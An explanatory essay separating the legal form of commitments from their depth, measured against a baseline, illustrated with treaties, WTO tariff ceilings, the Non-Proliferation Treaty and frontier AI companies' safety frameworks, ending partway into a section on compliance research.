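# Depth of Commitment and Legal Form as Separate Measures of an Agreement's Strength

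## Two questions to ask of any commitment

A commitment is an undertaking by a person, a company or a state to act in a certain way. People call some treaties, climate pledges and safety policies of advanced AI companies strong and others weak. "Strong" can refer to two different properties, and a commitment can have either one without the other.

Suppose a city has two taxi firms. The first signs a contract with the city council promising that every car will have a working seat belt for every seat. Council inspectors may check any car without notice, and the firm will pay 500 euros for each missing or broken belt they find. All the firm's cars have already had working belts for years. Its mechanics check the belts at each service and would keep doing so if the contract ended.

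The second firm runs sixty diesel cars. It puts a notice on its website that it hopes to replace most of them with electric ones over the next few years. "Hopes" and "the next few years" are vague, nobody has signed anything, and no customer could enforce the notice in court. But the firm had no plan to buy electric cars before it wrote the notice, and replacing most of the sixty means buying at least thirty-one, which would cost several years of profit.

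Which firm made the stronger commitment depends on whether the question is how firmly each is bound or what each is bound to do. The first firm is far more firmly bound, but the second has committed to a larger change. If both do exactly what they promised, the first firm's fleet will look the same in five years as it does now, while the second will have got rid of more than half of its cars.

The first question is about legal form, meaning how law-like a commitment is. This depends on whether it binds, how exact it is, and who may interpret and apply it. The second is about depth, meaning how far the commitment requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway. A commitment that requires little or no departure is shallow, even if the conduct it requires is valuable. For example, seat belts save lives, but a contract requiring them is shallow if the people it covers would wear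 them anyway.

Depth is measured from what is usually called the baseline, an estimate of what the party would have done anyway. Baselines differ, so the same words can be a shallow commitment for one party and a deep one for another. If half the belts in the first taxi firm's cars had been broken, the same contract would have required weeks of repairs. Depth depends on what a commitment requires, whether or not the party complies. If the second firm forgets about its notice and buys sixty new diesels, it has still made a deep promise, but has broken it.

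The distinction comes from the study of treaties. In the 1990s and 2000s, political scientists studying whether agreements change what states do increasingly worked on the same material as international lawyers. By the time of *Political Science Research on International Law* (2012), scholars had been urging the two fields to collaborate for more than two decades. This sense of depth goes back to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who wanted a way to tell demanding treaties from easy ones before drawing conclusions from how well states keep them, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* Four years later, a team of lawyers and political scientists, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), supplied the vocabulary for legal form in *The Concept of Legalization*. They deliberately left the content of a rule out of their definition, since a declaration that binds nobody can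 have exactly the same content as a treaty. The legal scholar Raustiala (2005) then examined depth and legal form together in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*. He observed that some agreements require deep changes of policy, while others "simply ratify the status quo ante", meaning they put existing practice on paper.

### What a frontier AI safety framework is

Since 2023, leading AI companies have been writing commitments of their own in frontier AI safety frameworks, which are published policies for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Examples of these frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the AGI Readiness Policy of Magic, a developer of coding models. Most frameworks cover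 similar dangers, chiefly AI that helps someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carries out serious cyberattacks, or can act or do research with little human involvement. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a company has to use its framework both to set out what it does about these risks and to justify its claim that those measures keep the risk at an acceptable level.

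Much of the content consists of what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call if-then commitments. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice build and use a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability, typically before release and sometimes also during training. If a model has the capability, the company must apply safeguards that it described beforehand. These may include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), limits on who may use the model and for what, and live monitoring of its use. Several companies acted on such commitments in 2025, applying heightened safeguards to new models as a precaution because their tests had set off early warnings or could not rule out that a model had crossed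 a threshold.

The most drastic "then" is to stop developing or deploying a model. METR, the research group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, reviewed twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and development in eight. The details differ a good deal between companies. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would stop developing a model at its "critical" level of risk. NVIDIA scored its models from one to five. A five required a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, and NVIDIA gave its own AI ethics committee as the example. xAI set its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models.

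Most of the twelve appeared after a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and also Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under it the companies undertook to:

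- assess the risks of their frontier models, including before deployment;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
- explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds;
- refrain, "in the extreme", from developing or deploying a model at all if they could not.

They also took on some duties of accountability and openness, and agreed to demonstrate all this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

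Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight signatories had not published one, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) names three Chinese companies among them, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Zhipu.ai, by then called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

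That index is one of several outside efforts to score the frameworks. An expert panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives each company letter grades, including one for its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria.

### What it means for a framework to be voluntary

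The Seoul text describes its contents as "voluntary commitments", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with the words "our voluntary framework". This means that the company chose to write the document and that there is no other party to it. A contract has a second party, who normally has to agree before the terms change and who can sue over a breach, and a treaty has other governments. With a voluntary framework, the company drafts the text, largely judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and rewrites the text when it sees a reason to.

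Under the Seoul commitments, the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that the companies publish updates and give their reasons. All twelve frameworks that METR examined contain provisions on updating.

Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy shows how revision works in practice. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Some of the changes are small. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days past the three-month interval set by its policy. It extended the interval to six months in the new version, explaining that rushed testing gives poorer results. In May 2025, it amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the company's systems and the skill to abuse it. Revisions can also add duties. The April 2026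 version gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in its governance, the power to approve the outside experts who review its risk reports.

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Until then it had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates the measures Anthropic expects to take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported this as the end of the company's pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities got too far ahead of safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset,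 and added that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP". Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management in the industry as still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, have begun to require some of these practices by law, including frameworks.

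"Voluntary" describes a framework's legal form. The framework's depth is separate, because a company can use documents with the same legal standing to commit to a costly change or to continue its existing routine.

### Four kinds of commitment

Form and depth are both matters of degree, but it helps to start with the extremes, which give four kinds of commitment. The first taxi company's contract is firm and shallow, and the second company's notice is loose and deep. The table below shows all four kinds using a promise not to smoke. The woman in it has never smoked and doesn't want to start. The man smokes a pack a day and would otherwise carry on.

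| | Shallow content | Deep content |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm form** | She signs a life-insurance contract at the non-smoker's rate. It requires a nicotine test every year, and the insurer raises the price if she fails. | He signs the same contract, with the same yearly test, and has to quit before the first one. |
| **Loose form** | She tells a friend over dinner that she will try to keep off cigarettes. | He tells his family on New Year's Eve that he means to give up smoking this year. |

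## Legal form: obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues measure legal form by obligation, precision and delegation. The more a commitment has of these, the higher its degree of what they call legalization. They had agreements between states in mind, but their definitions also fit commitments by other actors. The man who smokes a pack a day has to quit to keep either his insurance rate or his New Year's resolution, but the insurance contract is firmer because he has signed it (obligation), a nicotine test leaves little doubt about what counts as smoking (precision), and he and the insurer can go to court if they disagree about the result (delegation).

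### The three dimensions

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a party. A state under a legal obligation may not drop it just because its preferences have changed. If it breaks the rule, the injured state can make a legal claim and ask for reparation, and the two then have to argue about what the rule means and whether it applies. When a declaration creates no legal duties, a disappointed state can only protest and apply political pressure. Many instruments fall in between. Some treaties have escape clauses for emergencies, and some commit the parties only to try. Most arms control agreements let a state leave once it decides for itself that events have endangered its supreme interests.

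Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is precise, whereas a ban on reckless driving leaves a judge to decide afterwards which driving was reckless. The least precise rules are so general that nobody could tell whether a party has complied. Vagueness matters less where a court often applies the rule, because its rulings make the rule more exact over time. Few international rules have such a court, so governments usually decide for themselves what a vague rule means for their own conduct.

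Delegation is the authority that parties give outsiders to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules. Abbott and colleagues grade it on two scales. The scale for disputes rises from bargaining between the parties through mediation, nonbinding arbitration and binding arbitration to courts where private persons can bring cases. The scale for making and carrying out rules rises from a forum where states only negotiate to a body that issues binding regulations and enforces them centrally.

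Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. They could have added a tribunal without changing the ban. Some combinations are rare in practice. States almost never give a court real power over rules that do not bind them. Raustiala denies that legality comes in degrees and treats every agreement as either binding or nonbinding.

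### Eight types of agreement

Abbott and colleagues also offer a simpler version in which each dimension is either high or low. That gives eight combinations, which they list roughly from most to least legalized.

| Type | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on intellectual property; International Criminal Court |
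| II | High | Low | High | Original competition rules of the European Economic Community |
| III | High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987); US–Soviet arms control treaties |
| IV | Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, the plan for sustainable development from the 1992 Rio conference |
| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) |
| VI | Low | Low | High (moderate) | World Bank; other specialized agencies of the United Nations |
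| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act (1975); technical standards |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Group of 7; balance of power |

TRIPs, the intellectual property agreement in the top row, binds every WTO member and is very detailed. When Abbott and colleagues wrote, members could take a dispute about it to a panel and then to an appeal tribunal. The United States has since spent six years blocking appointments to that tribunal, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. An agreement can therefore lose delegation without any change to its text.

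The Vienna Convention binds its parties, but most of its provisions are general encouragement, and no independent body has authority over it. Two years after the convention, governments added the Montreal Protocol, whose rules were binding, elaborate and exact, and the ozone regime moved from row V to row III. This classification doesn't measure how much either treaty affected emissions.

The Helsinki Final Act came out of a conference on security and cooperation in Europe. The participating states ruled out registering it with the United Nations to make clear that it was not a treaty. Abbott and colleagues describe it as only moderately precise, but the table has only two grades, high and low, and the Act's precision counts as high. A purely voluntary AI safety framework is also low on obligation and delegation, so it would belong in the same row as the Act if the company wrote it in precise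 terms, and in row VIII if it did not.

In ordering the rows, Abbott and colleagues gave obligation the most weight, delegation the next most and precision the least. They put no numbers on these weights, but they placed Agenda 21, which does not bind anyone, one row above the Vienna Convention, which binds its parties but is vague and gives no body authority to apply it. Precision and delegation together must therefore count for more than obligation alone. Weights of 4 for obligation, 3 for delegation and 2 for precision would produce this order, with the eight rows scoring 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0. If obligation counted for 6 instead, Agenda 21 and the Vienna Convention would change places.

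Abbott and colleagues say their table "should be read indicatively, not as a strict ordering". They write that the Vienna Convention might in some settings count as more legalized than Agenda 21. One reason is that "high" delegation in rows IV and VI is only moderate, because the agencies there administer programmes and do not judge disputes. They also think one could reasonably rank the Helsinki Final Act above some of the arrangements in row VI. The ranking is more secure in the top rows than in the middle ones, though they regard many row II regimes as virtually equal to those in row I.

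### What the definition leaves out

All three dimensions are features of rules and procedures. The definition excludes domestic implementation and compliance because these are possible effects of legalization. If a researcher counted a treaty as more legalized when states complied with it, she would find that the most legalized treaties had the best compliance, but only because of how she had defined legalization. She could not then test whether binding rules and courts change how states behave.

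Other contributors to the same journal issue asked whether legalization improves compliance, and their answers were mixed. *Introduction*, by Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, summarizes a study of torture, disappearances and democratization in Latin America. The degree of legalization varied considerably among the three, yet all improved markedly in the 1980s and 1990s. A study of the trade regime, one of the most legalized in the world, cast doubt on whether legalization helps compliance and cooperation. Neither finding would make sense if legalization were defined to include compliance.

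Abbott and colleagues also exclude a rule's content, including its stringency, meaning how demanding the rule is. The argument about effects doesn't apply to stringency, which is already part of the rule when governments adopt it. They exclude content because it and legalization are "distinct characteristics", as when a declaration has the same content as a treaty. The separation has a similar benefit, because testing whether governments accept courts mainly for undemanding rules requires a score for legal form that does not already include stringency.

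Depth falls outside the definition too, since neither a rule's content nor a party's baseline has any bearing on obligation, precision or delegation.

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, criticized the definition as "unnecessarily narrow". They wanted it to include the legitimacy of law, its fit with custom and social practice, and people's participation in making it. The main complaint in *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), a tart reply, is that the critics had not produced a broader concept that was also coherent. This dispute was about what makes a rule law. Legitimacy and custom may help to explain why people obey a rule, but they don't measure how much it demands, so depth would still have to be measured separately under the broader definition.

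### A binding rule that asks for nothing new

*The Concept of Legalization* uses a driving example in a footnote to show that a precise rule need not constrain people more than a general one. Drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour would not slow down for a precise speed limit of 55. If a sign instead read "drive slowly", and they took this to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed, they would slow to 40.

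Suppose a statute, police and courts also back the limit of 55. The limit is then high on obligation, precision and delegation and belongs in row I with the International Criminal Court, but the drivers still drive at 50.

Many international trade rules resemble this speed limit. WTO members promise one another a maximum tariff, or import tax, for each product they agree to cover. The World Bank's *Types of Tariffs* explains that a member may raise or lower its general tariff freely below this ceiling. If it exceeds the ceiling, other members can take it to dispute settlement, and if it still does not back down, they can ask to raise their own tariffs in return. The promise is binding, exact to the percentage point and subject to the judgment of outsiders, so it belongs at or near the top of the table by the criteria of Abbott and colleagues.

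Many governments charge tariffs far below their ceilings. The averages below are for 2024 and come from *World Tariff Profiles 2025* (WTO, ITC and UNCTAD). All four members have accepted a ceiling on every product.

| WTO member | Average ceiling | Average general tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 41.9% | 6.7% |
| Brazil | 31.4% | 12.0% |
| Chile | 25.1% | 6.0% |
| European Union | 5.0% | 5.0% |

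Chile is the simplest case because it charges a flat 6 percent tariff on almost all imports. WTO's *Chile* lists a ceiling of 25 percent for shoes. At the general rate, an importer pays $6,000 on $100,000 worth of shoes, but Chile could charge $25,000 without breaking its promise. The European Union has made the same kind of promise under the same dispute system, but on average it has no room to raise its tariffs. A legalization score would not distinguish the two promises because their legal form is the same.

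Chile's ceilings stop a future government from charging 40 percent, and exporters may value that even if no Chilean government ever wants to. The World Bank notes that trade economists argue a large gap between ceiling and tariff makes a country's policy less predictable, which implies that a ceiling closer to the actual rate would give exporters more assurance. But it is hard to know whether a ceiling restrains a government that has never tried to go above it. Goldstein and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose members had so far been committed to it. They write that whether its constraints bind will only become clear once a government is unhappy with a major part of it. A high score for legal form can't show in advance whether constraints bind, because the score would be the same either way.

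Legalization is still a sound measure of form. If the score dropped whenever a rule required nothing new, the same speed limit, with the same police and courts, would score higher on a road full of fast drivers than on a road full of slow ones, so the score would no longer measure the law alone. Abbott and colleagues also did not claim that more legalization is better. They thought that softer arrangements may sometimes best suit the parties' different interests, and they cited an argument that highly legalized trade rules can hinder freer trade.

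Leaving depth out of the score becomes a flaw when someone reads the score as the overall strength of a commitment. This mistake is easy to make because Abbott and colleagues speak of "hard" law and describe TRIPs as "strong on all three elements". Without the phrase "on all three elements", "strong" sounds like a judgment on how much TRIPs demands of its members, which the three elements do not measure.

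Using legal form to measure depth would be a large mistake in Chile's case. According to *Foreign Trade*, an account of the country's trade policy, Chile unilaterally cut its general tariff from 35 percent to 6 percent between 1985 and 2003. A ranking by legal form would put Chile's WTO tariff ceilings at the top and this cut at the bottom, because Chile had no obligation to anyone to make it. Yet the ceilings would let Chile reverse about two-thirds of the cut without breaking its WTO commitment.

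## Depth: departure from what a party would have done anyway

The depth of Chile's tariff ceiling on shoes depends on how the highest tariff it allows compares with the tariff Chile would have charged without it. The ceiling is in a public document, but the tariff Chile would have charged can't be observed. Having to estimate it causes most of the difficulty in measuring depth.

### Two definitions

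Downs and colleagues define depth twice on the same page. They first describe it as the extent to which an agreement captures the collective benefits that perfect cooperation in one policy area would bring. They then say that the required departure from what states would have done without the agreement is a more useful measure. (Some economists use the word differently, for how far a trade agreement reaches behind the border into matters such as environmental standards.)

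Suppose several countries share a lake, and one of them discharges phosphorus into it. Without an agreement, it would be discharging 120 tonnes a year five years from now. The best level for everyone around the lake, counting both the damage and the cost of preventing it, is 40 tonnes. An agreement sets a limit of 95 tonnes. The country must then discharge 25 tonnes less than it otherwise would, which is its depth under the second definition. Under the first, if each tonne does equal harm, the agreement achieves 25 of the 80 tonnes of reduction needed to reach the best level, or 31 percent.

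The first definition needs the figure of 40, and that is hard to get. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, defend a formula that runs into the same problem. It scores how well an international regime, meaning the rules and institutions for some problem, has worked:

effectiveness = (level without the regime − actual level) ÷ (level without the regime − best level)

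If the country's discharges actually fell to 80 tonnes, the score would be 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. The formula resembles the first definition of depth but uses what happened instead of what the agreement required. Oran Young, a leading scholar of regimes, objected that people disagree about what "best" means. An economist might stop cutting phosphorus when preventing the next tonne would cost more than the harm it does, while an ecologist might look for a threshold beyond which the lake dies. Hovi and colleagues accepted some of Young's criticisms and answered others. Young (2003) replied in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* that they had still not solved the problem of how to determine the best level or the level without the regime.

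Downs and colleagues chose the second definition because it is hard to know what an ideal treaty could achieve. Their definition requires only an estimate of what states would have done anyway. They admit that this definition makes cooperation look too shallow where states have little to gain from it. If the best level for the lake were 115 tonnes, a limit of 115 would capture every available benefit but count as a departure of only 5 tonnes.

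Useless departures also count as deep under the second definition. A promise to paint every lighthouse purple is deep if nobody would otherwise have done it. This matters little for the agreements Downs and colleagues had in mind, which require states to reduce something harmful, such as tariffs or pollution.

### The formula and two ways to fill it in

For a promise to reduce something, the second definition amounts to a subtraction:

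depth = baseline level − committed level

For a promise to do more of something, such as planting trees, the baseline is subtracted from the promised level instead. If the result is negative, the party would have more than met the promise anyway, so the depth is zero. For Chile's ceiling on shoes, with the general tariff as the baseline, the result is 6 − 25 = −19.

The committed level comes from the text of the agreement. Downs and colleagues note that the depth a treaty actually achieves may be quite different, but they use the level in the treaty because people judge compliance against it.

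When there is no trustworthy estimate of what would have happened, they suggest using as the baseline either the status quo when the parties signed or a projection of the year-to-year change before then. The table applies both baselines to two countries that each discharge 100 tonnes into the lake at signing and promise to discharge no more than 95 five years later.

| | Discharges had been rising by 4 tonnes a year | Discharges had been falling by 4 tonnes a year |
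|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 100 | 100 |
| Depth measured from the status quo | 100 − 95 = 5 | 100 − 95 = 5 |
| Trend, projected five years ahead | 120 | 80 |
| Depth measured from the trend | 120 − 95 = 25 | 80 − 95 = −15, so zero |

The promises are equally deep when measured from the status quo, but when measured from the trend, one country must prevent 25 tonnes of discharges while the other could slow its clean-up and still keep its promise. The trend is the better baseline if whatever drove the change will continue. The status quo is better if discharges rose only because one fertilizer plant was expanding and the expansion is now complete.

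Downs and colleagues call either estimate "obviously quite crude", and their own arms control cases show why. SALT II, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, required significant cuts in missile launchers and bombers. But it let both sides have 40 percent more long-range missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 percent. The agreement therefore looks much deeper when measured by launchers than by weapons. Its limits also matched the two sides' existing plans very closely, so plans can sometimes serve as a baseline too.

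The later START agreement cut warheads by about 40 percent, a large cut compared with either the status quo or the trend. Downs and colleagues still hesitated to call it deep, because both baselines described a Soviet Union that no longer existed. They point out that nobody would measure NATO's depth by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

When a government drops a rule, researchers can observe what people do without it. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) discusses Montana, which replaced its numerical speed limit for daytime driving with a duty to drive reasonably. In the first months, the share of motorists driving faster than 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent. Even this baseline is imperfect, because most of the fast drivers came from other states and the lack of a limit may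 have attracted some of them. Such experiments are rare, so the baseline is usually an informed guess. A party that supplies its own baseline, as in many emissions pledges, has a reason to guess high.

### What depth does not measure

A rule's stringency doesn't depend on what the party already does. A ban on murder is about as strict as a rule can be, since it permits no murders. But Raustiala remarks that most people would not commit murder even if it were legal, so for them the ban is shallow.

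Whether a promise is adequate depends on what the problem requires. A fishing fleet that would otherwise keep catching 1,000 tonnes of cod a year makes a deep promise if it agrees to catch 600. If the cod can survive a catch of no more than 300 tonnes, the promise is inadequate. In other waters with the same limit, a fleet that already catches 250 tonnes could promise to stay below 300, and its promise would be adequate but shallow.

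Depth is different from cost, but the two are easy to confuse because large changes are often expensive. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) explains deep cooperation partly in terms of cost, as agreements that forbid conduct states find hard to give up or require conduct that is costly in the short term. But if an office that prints everything on one side of the paper promised to use both sides, it could cut its paper use almost in half, a large departure, by changing a setting. A steelworks might spend millions to remove the last 2 percent of its emissions, a small departure.

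A party complies when its conduct matches the rule. In the late 1980s Los Angeles exceeded the federal ozone limit on as many as 180 days a year, and the estimate for 1999 was still nearly 60. The limit therefore required more than the city was already doing. Raustiala still thinks the Clean Air Act helped clean the air in many cities, which would make it effective despite poor compliance.

Raustiala uses "effectiveness" to mean the desired change in behaviour that a rule causes. When the former Soviet economies collapsed, factories closed and pollution fell, so those states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties. The treaties had not caused the fall in pollution, so their effectiveness there was zero, however deep the cuts they required. Raustiala expected many violations once the economies recovered.

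A critic who calls an AI company's safeguards "weak" could mean that the company's promise is shallow, that its standard is lax, or that the safeguards are inadequate for the danger. Suppose three companies promise to protect their model weights from thieves, and security is rated from 1 to 10, with anything below 5 counted as lax. The companies need different levels of security because some models are more dangerous, or more attractive to thieves, than others.

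| Company | Security it would have had anyway | Security it promises | Security it needs | What is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | 8 | 7 | The promise is shallow |
| Birch | 1 | 4 | 3 | The standard is lax |
| Cedar | 2 | 7 | 9 | The safeguards are inadequate |

Cedar has made the deepest promise of the three, but it is the only one whose promised security would be too low for its model. Alder's promise adds nothing to its security, which was already good enough. Birch's standard is sufficient for its own model, though it would be reckless to use it for Cedar's.

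### Promises not to backslide

Depth is harder to calculate when a party promises to continue what it is already doing. Raustiala observes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges many states only to continue going without nuclear weapons, and that the causal link between the treaty and their conduct is therefore very weak. For a state that had no weapons and no programme when it signed, the baseline is zero whether it is taken from the status quo or from the trend. The committed level is also zero, so the depth is zero with either baseline.

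But while such a state remains a party, the treaty also forbids it to build bombs if it later changes its mind. Suppose a government had no bombs in 1970 and, without the treaty, would have built twenty by 1990. Its promise required no change in 1970, but by 1990 it required the government to have twenty fewer bombs than it otherwise would have had. Measuring the depth of such a promise requires a forecast of what the state would have done without it in every year the promise lasts.

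Nobody has a good forecast of which countries would have built nuclear weapons without the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, only North Korea had withdrawn in fifty years, and no country had produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That record would look much the same whether the treaty had restrained its members or most of them had never wanted a bomb. Thirteen quantitative studies have examined the link between the treaty and the spread of weapons, with varied results, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* raises the possibility that statistics cannot settle the question.

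What Iran would do without the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be changing. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament discussed leaving the treaty in November 2026. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had said that the country might leave if military action against it resumed. On 23 November the foreign ministry said that Iran had not decided to leave, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). The talk of leaving may be a bargaining tactic. If it is sincere, the treaty now stands in the way of something that at least some Iranian politicians want, and it has become deeper for Iran without any change to its text.

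Trade gives better numbers. In the 1990s the United States charged its ordinary low tariffs on Chinese goods, but Congress voted every year on whether to end them, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to do so three times. In 2000 the average tariff was 4 percent and would have risen to 31 percent if such a bill had become law. The threat ended when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, although actual tariffs hardly changed. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) estimates that the end of the threat explains more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. Firms had been waiting to export because entering a new market requires investments they cannot recover. The effect appeared only in industries that require such investments.

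Measured from the status quo, the American commitment had a depth of 4 − 4 = 0. A better measure weights the departure by the chance that it would have been needed:

expected depth = chance of backsliding × size of the backsliding

*Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) estimates that traders saw an average chance of about 3.2 percent a year that China would lose the low tariffs. The tariff would then have risen by 27 percentage points, so the expected depth for a single year is 0.032 × 27, or about 0.9 points. If the yearly chance had stayed the same, and the low tariffs would never have come back once lost, the chance of losing them within five years would have been 15 percent. The expected depth would have been about 4 points in the fifth year and about 7.5 in the tenth.

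Handley and Limão put the gain to American consumers at the equivalent of a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points. The two teams used different models, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but a promise can clearly have effects out of proportion to its expected depth when people make long-term plans around it. China also promised not to raise its import tariffs above a ceiling. In separate work on Chinese firms' purchases of foreign inputs, Handley and Limão estimate that the added certainty shifted firms towards imported inputs more than the actual tariff cuts of 2000 to 2006 did. A ceiling like Chile's may therefore have some depth after all, depending on how likely a future government would otherwise have been to exceed it.

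### Promises with a trigger

The "if" in an AI company's if-then commitment may never happen, so the same kind of sum applies:

expected depth = chance of the trigger × departure then required

Suppose a company promises to withhold a model for twelve months if tests show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and there is a 10 percent chance of that result. If the company would otherwise have released the model at once, the departure is twelve months and the expected depth is 1.2 months. But a company with that test result might well have held the model back for nine months anyway, out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. Then the departure is three months and the expected depth is 0.3 months. The right baseline is what the company would do after the bad result without the promise, and its usual conduct may be a poor guide to that.

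The company also partly controls how likely the trigger is. It can raise the threshold without weakening the promised response. If no model could ever reach the threshold, the expected depth is zero, even if the promised response is to shut down the company.

Expected depth treats a 1 percent chance of a hundred-month delay as equal to a certain delay of one month. This is a limitation, because someone who values the promise as insurance against a catastrophe would want to know the chance and the departure separately. The company has to run the tests, however, whether or not they find anything, so their depth depends on how much testing it would have done without the promise.

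### One text, several depths

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Argentina called "the disarmament of the disarmed", gives different duties to different members. The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* describes a bargain in which the five recognized nuclear powers would work towards disarmament and help the others with peaceful nuclear technology, and the others would never seek nuclear weapons.

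Depth can vary just as much when every party has the same duty, as with the two countries on the lake. Their average depth, measured from the trend, is 12.5 tonnes, which is not the figure for either country. Raustiala suggests in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* that the differences behind such averages usually follow a pattern. Powerful states can shape an agreement to suit themselves, so weaker ones probably have to make the larger changes. States for which an agreement would be especially deep are also less likely to join it, so the members' average may be a poor guide to how much it would require of the states that stayed out. He concedes that working out a separate figure for each state would be enormously complicated. It is more manageable for a dozen AI companies, though an outsider would still need to know what each had planned.

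### Promises to disclose

A restaurant might promise to display its hygiene reports in the window. If it would otherwise have kept them private, the promise is deep with respect to disclosure, but it does not require any change in how the cooks handle food.

Many agreements combine both kinds of duty, and each needs its own baseline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections. For a state that had never wanted a bomb and had never let foreign inspectors into its nuclear plants, the promise not to build weapons was shallow, but the promise to accept inspections was deep. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was likewise deep for any company that would otherwise have kept its policy private, even if it already had the safeguards the policy described.

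Disclosure may well change conduct. The restaurant may clean its kitchen because customers can now read the reports, and CSIS describes a similar argument that states have more to lose by cheating on the Non-Proliferation Treaty when information about their behaviour is available to others. A cleaner kitchen would make the promise more effective but not deeper, because the restaurant could keep its word by displaying terrible reports.

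## Why high compliance can be a sign of shallow commitments

Compliance is easier to observe than depth. A passerby can see whether the restaurant has put its hygiene reports in the window, but not whether it would have done so without the promise. Researchers studying whether agreements work therefore often start with how well the parties keep them. By the early 1990s, compliance with treaties looked good, and some scholars concluded that international agreements need little enforcement.

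### The managerial school

Downs and colleagues call these scholars the managerial school, because they think violations should be managed rather than punished. Two of its leading members were Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, quote the lawyer Louis Henkin's well-known remark that nearly all nations keep "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time", but do not claim to have measured how often states comply. They know of no evidence for the remark and doubt that anyone could supply it. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and it is unclear how a statistician should weigh the invasions against the cases where Iraq did not invade.

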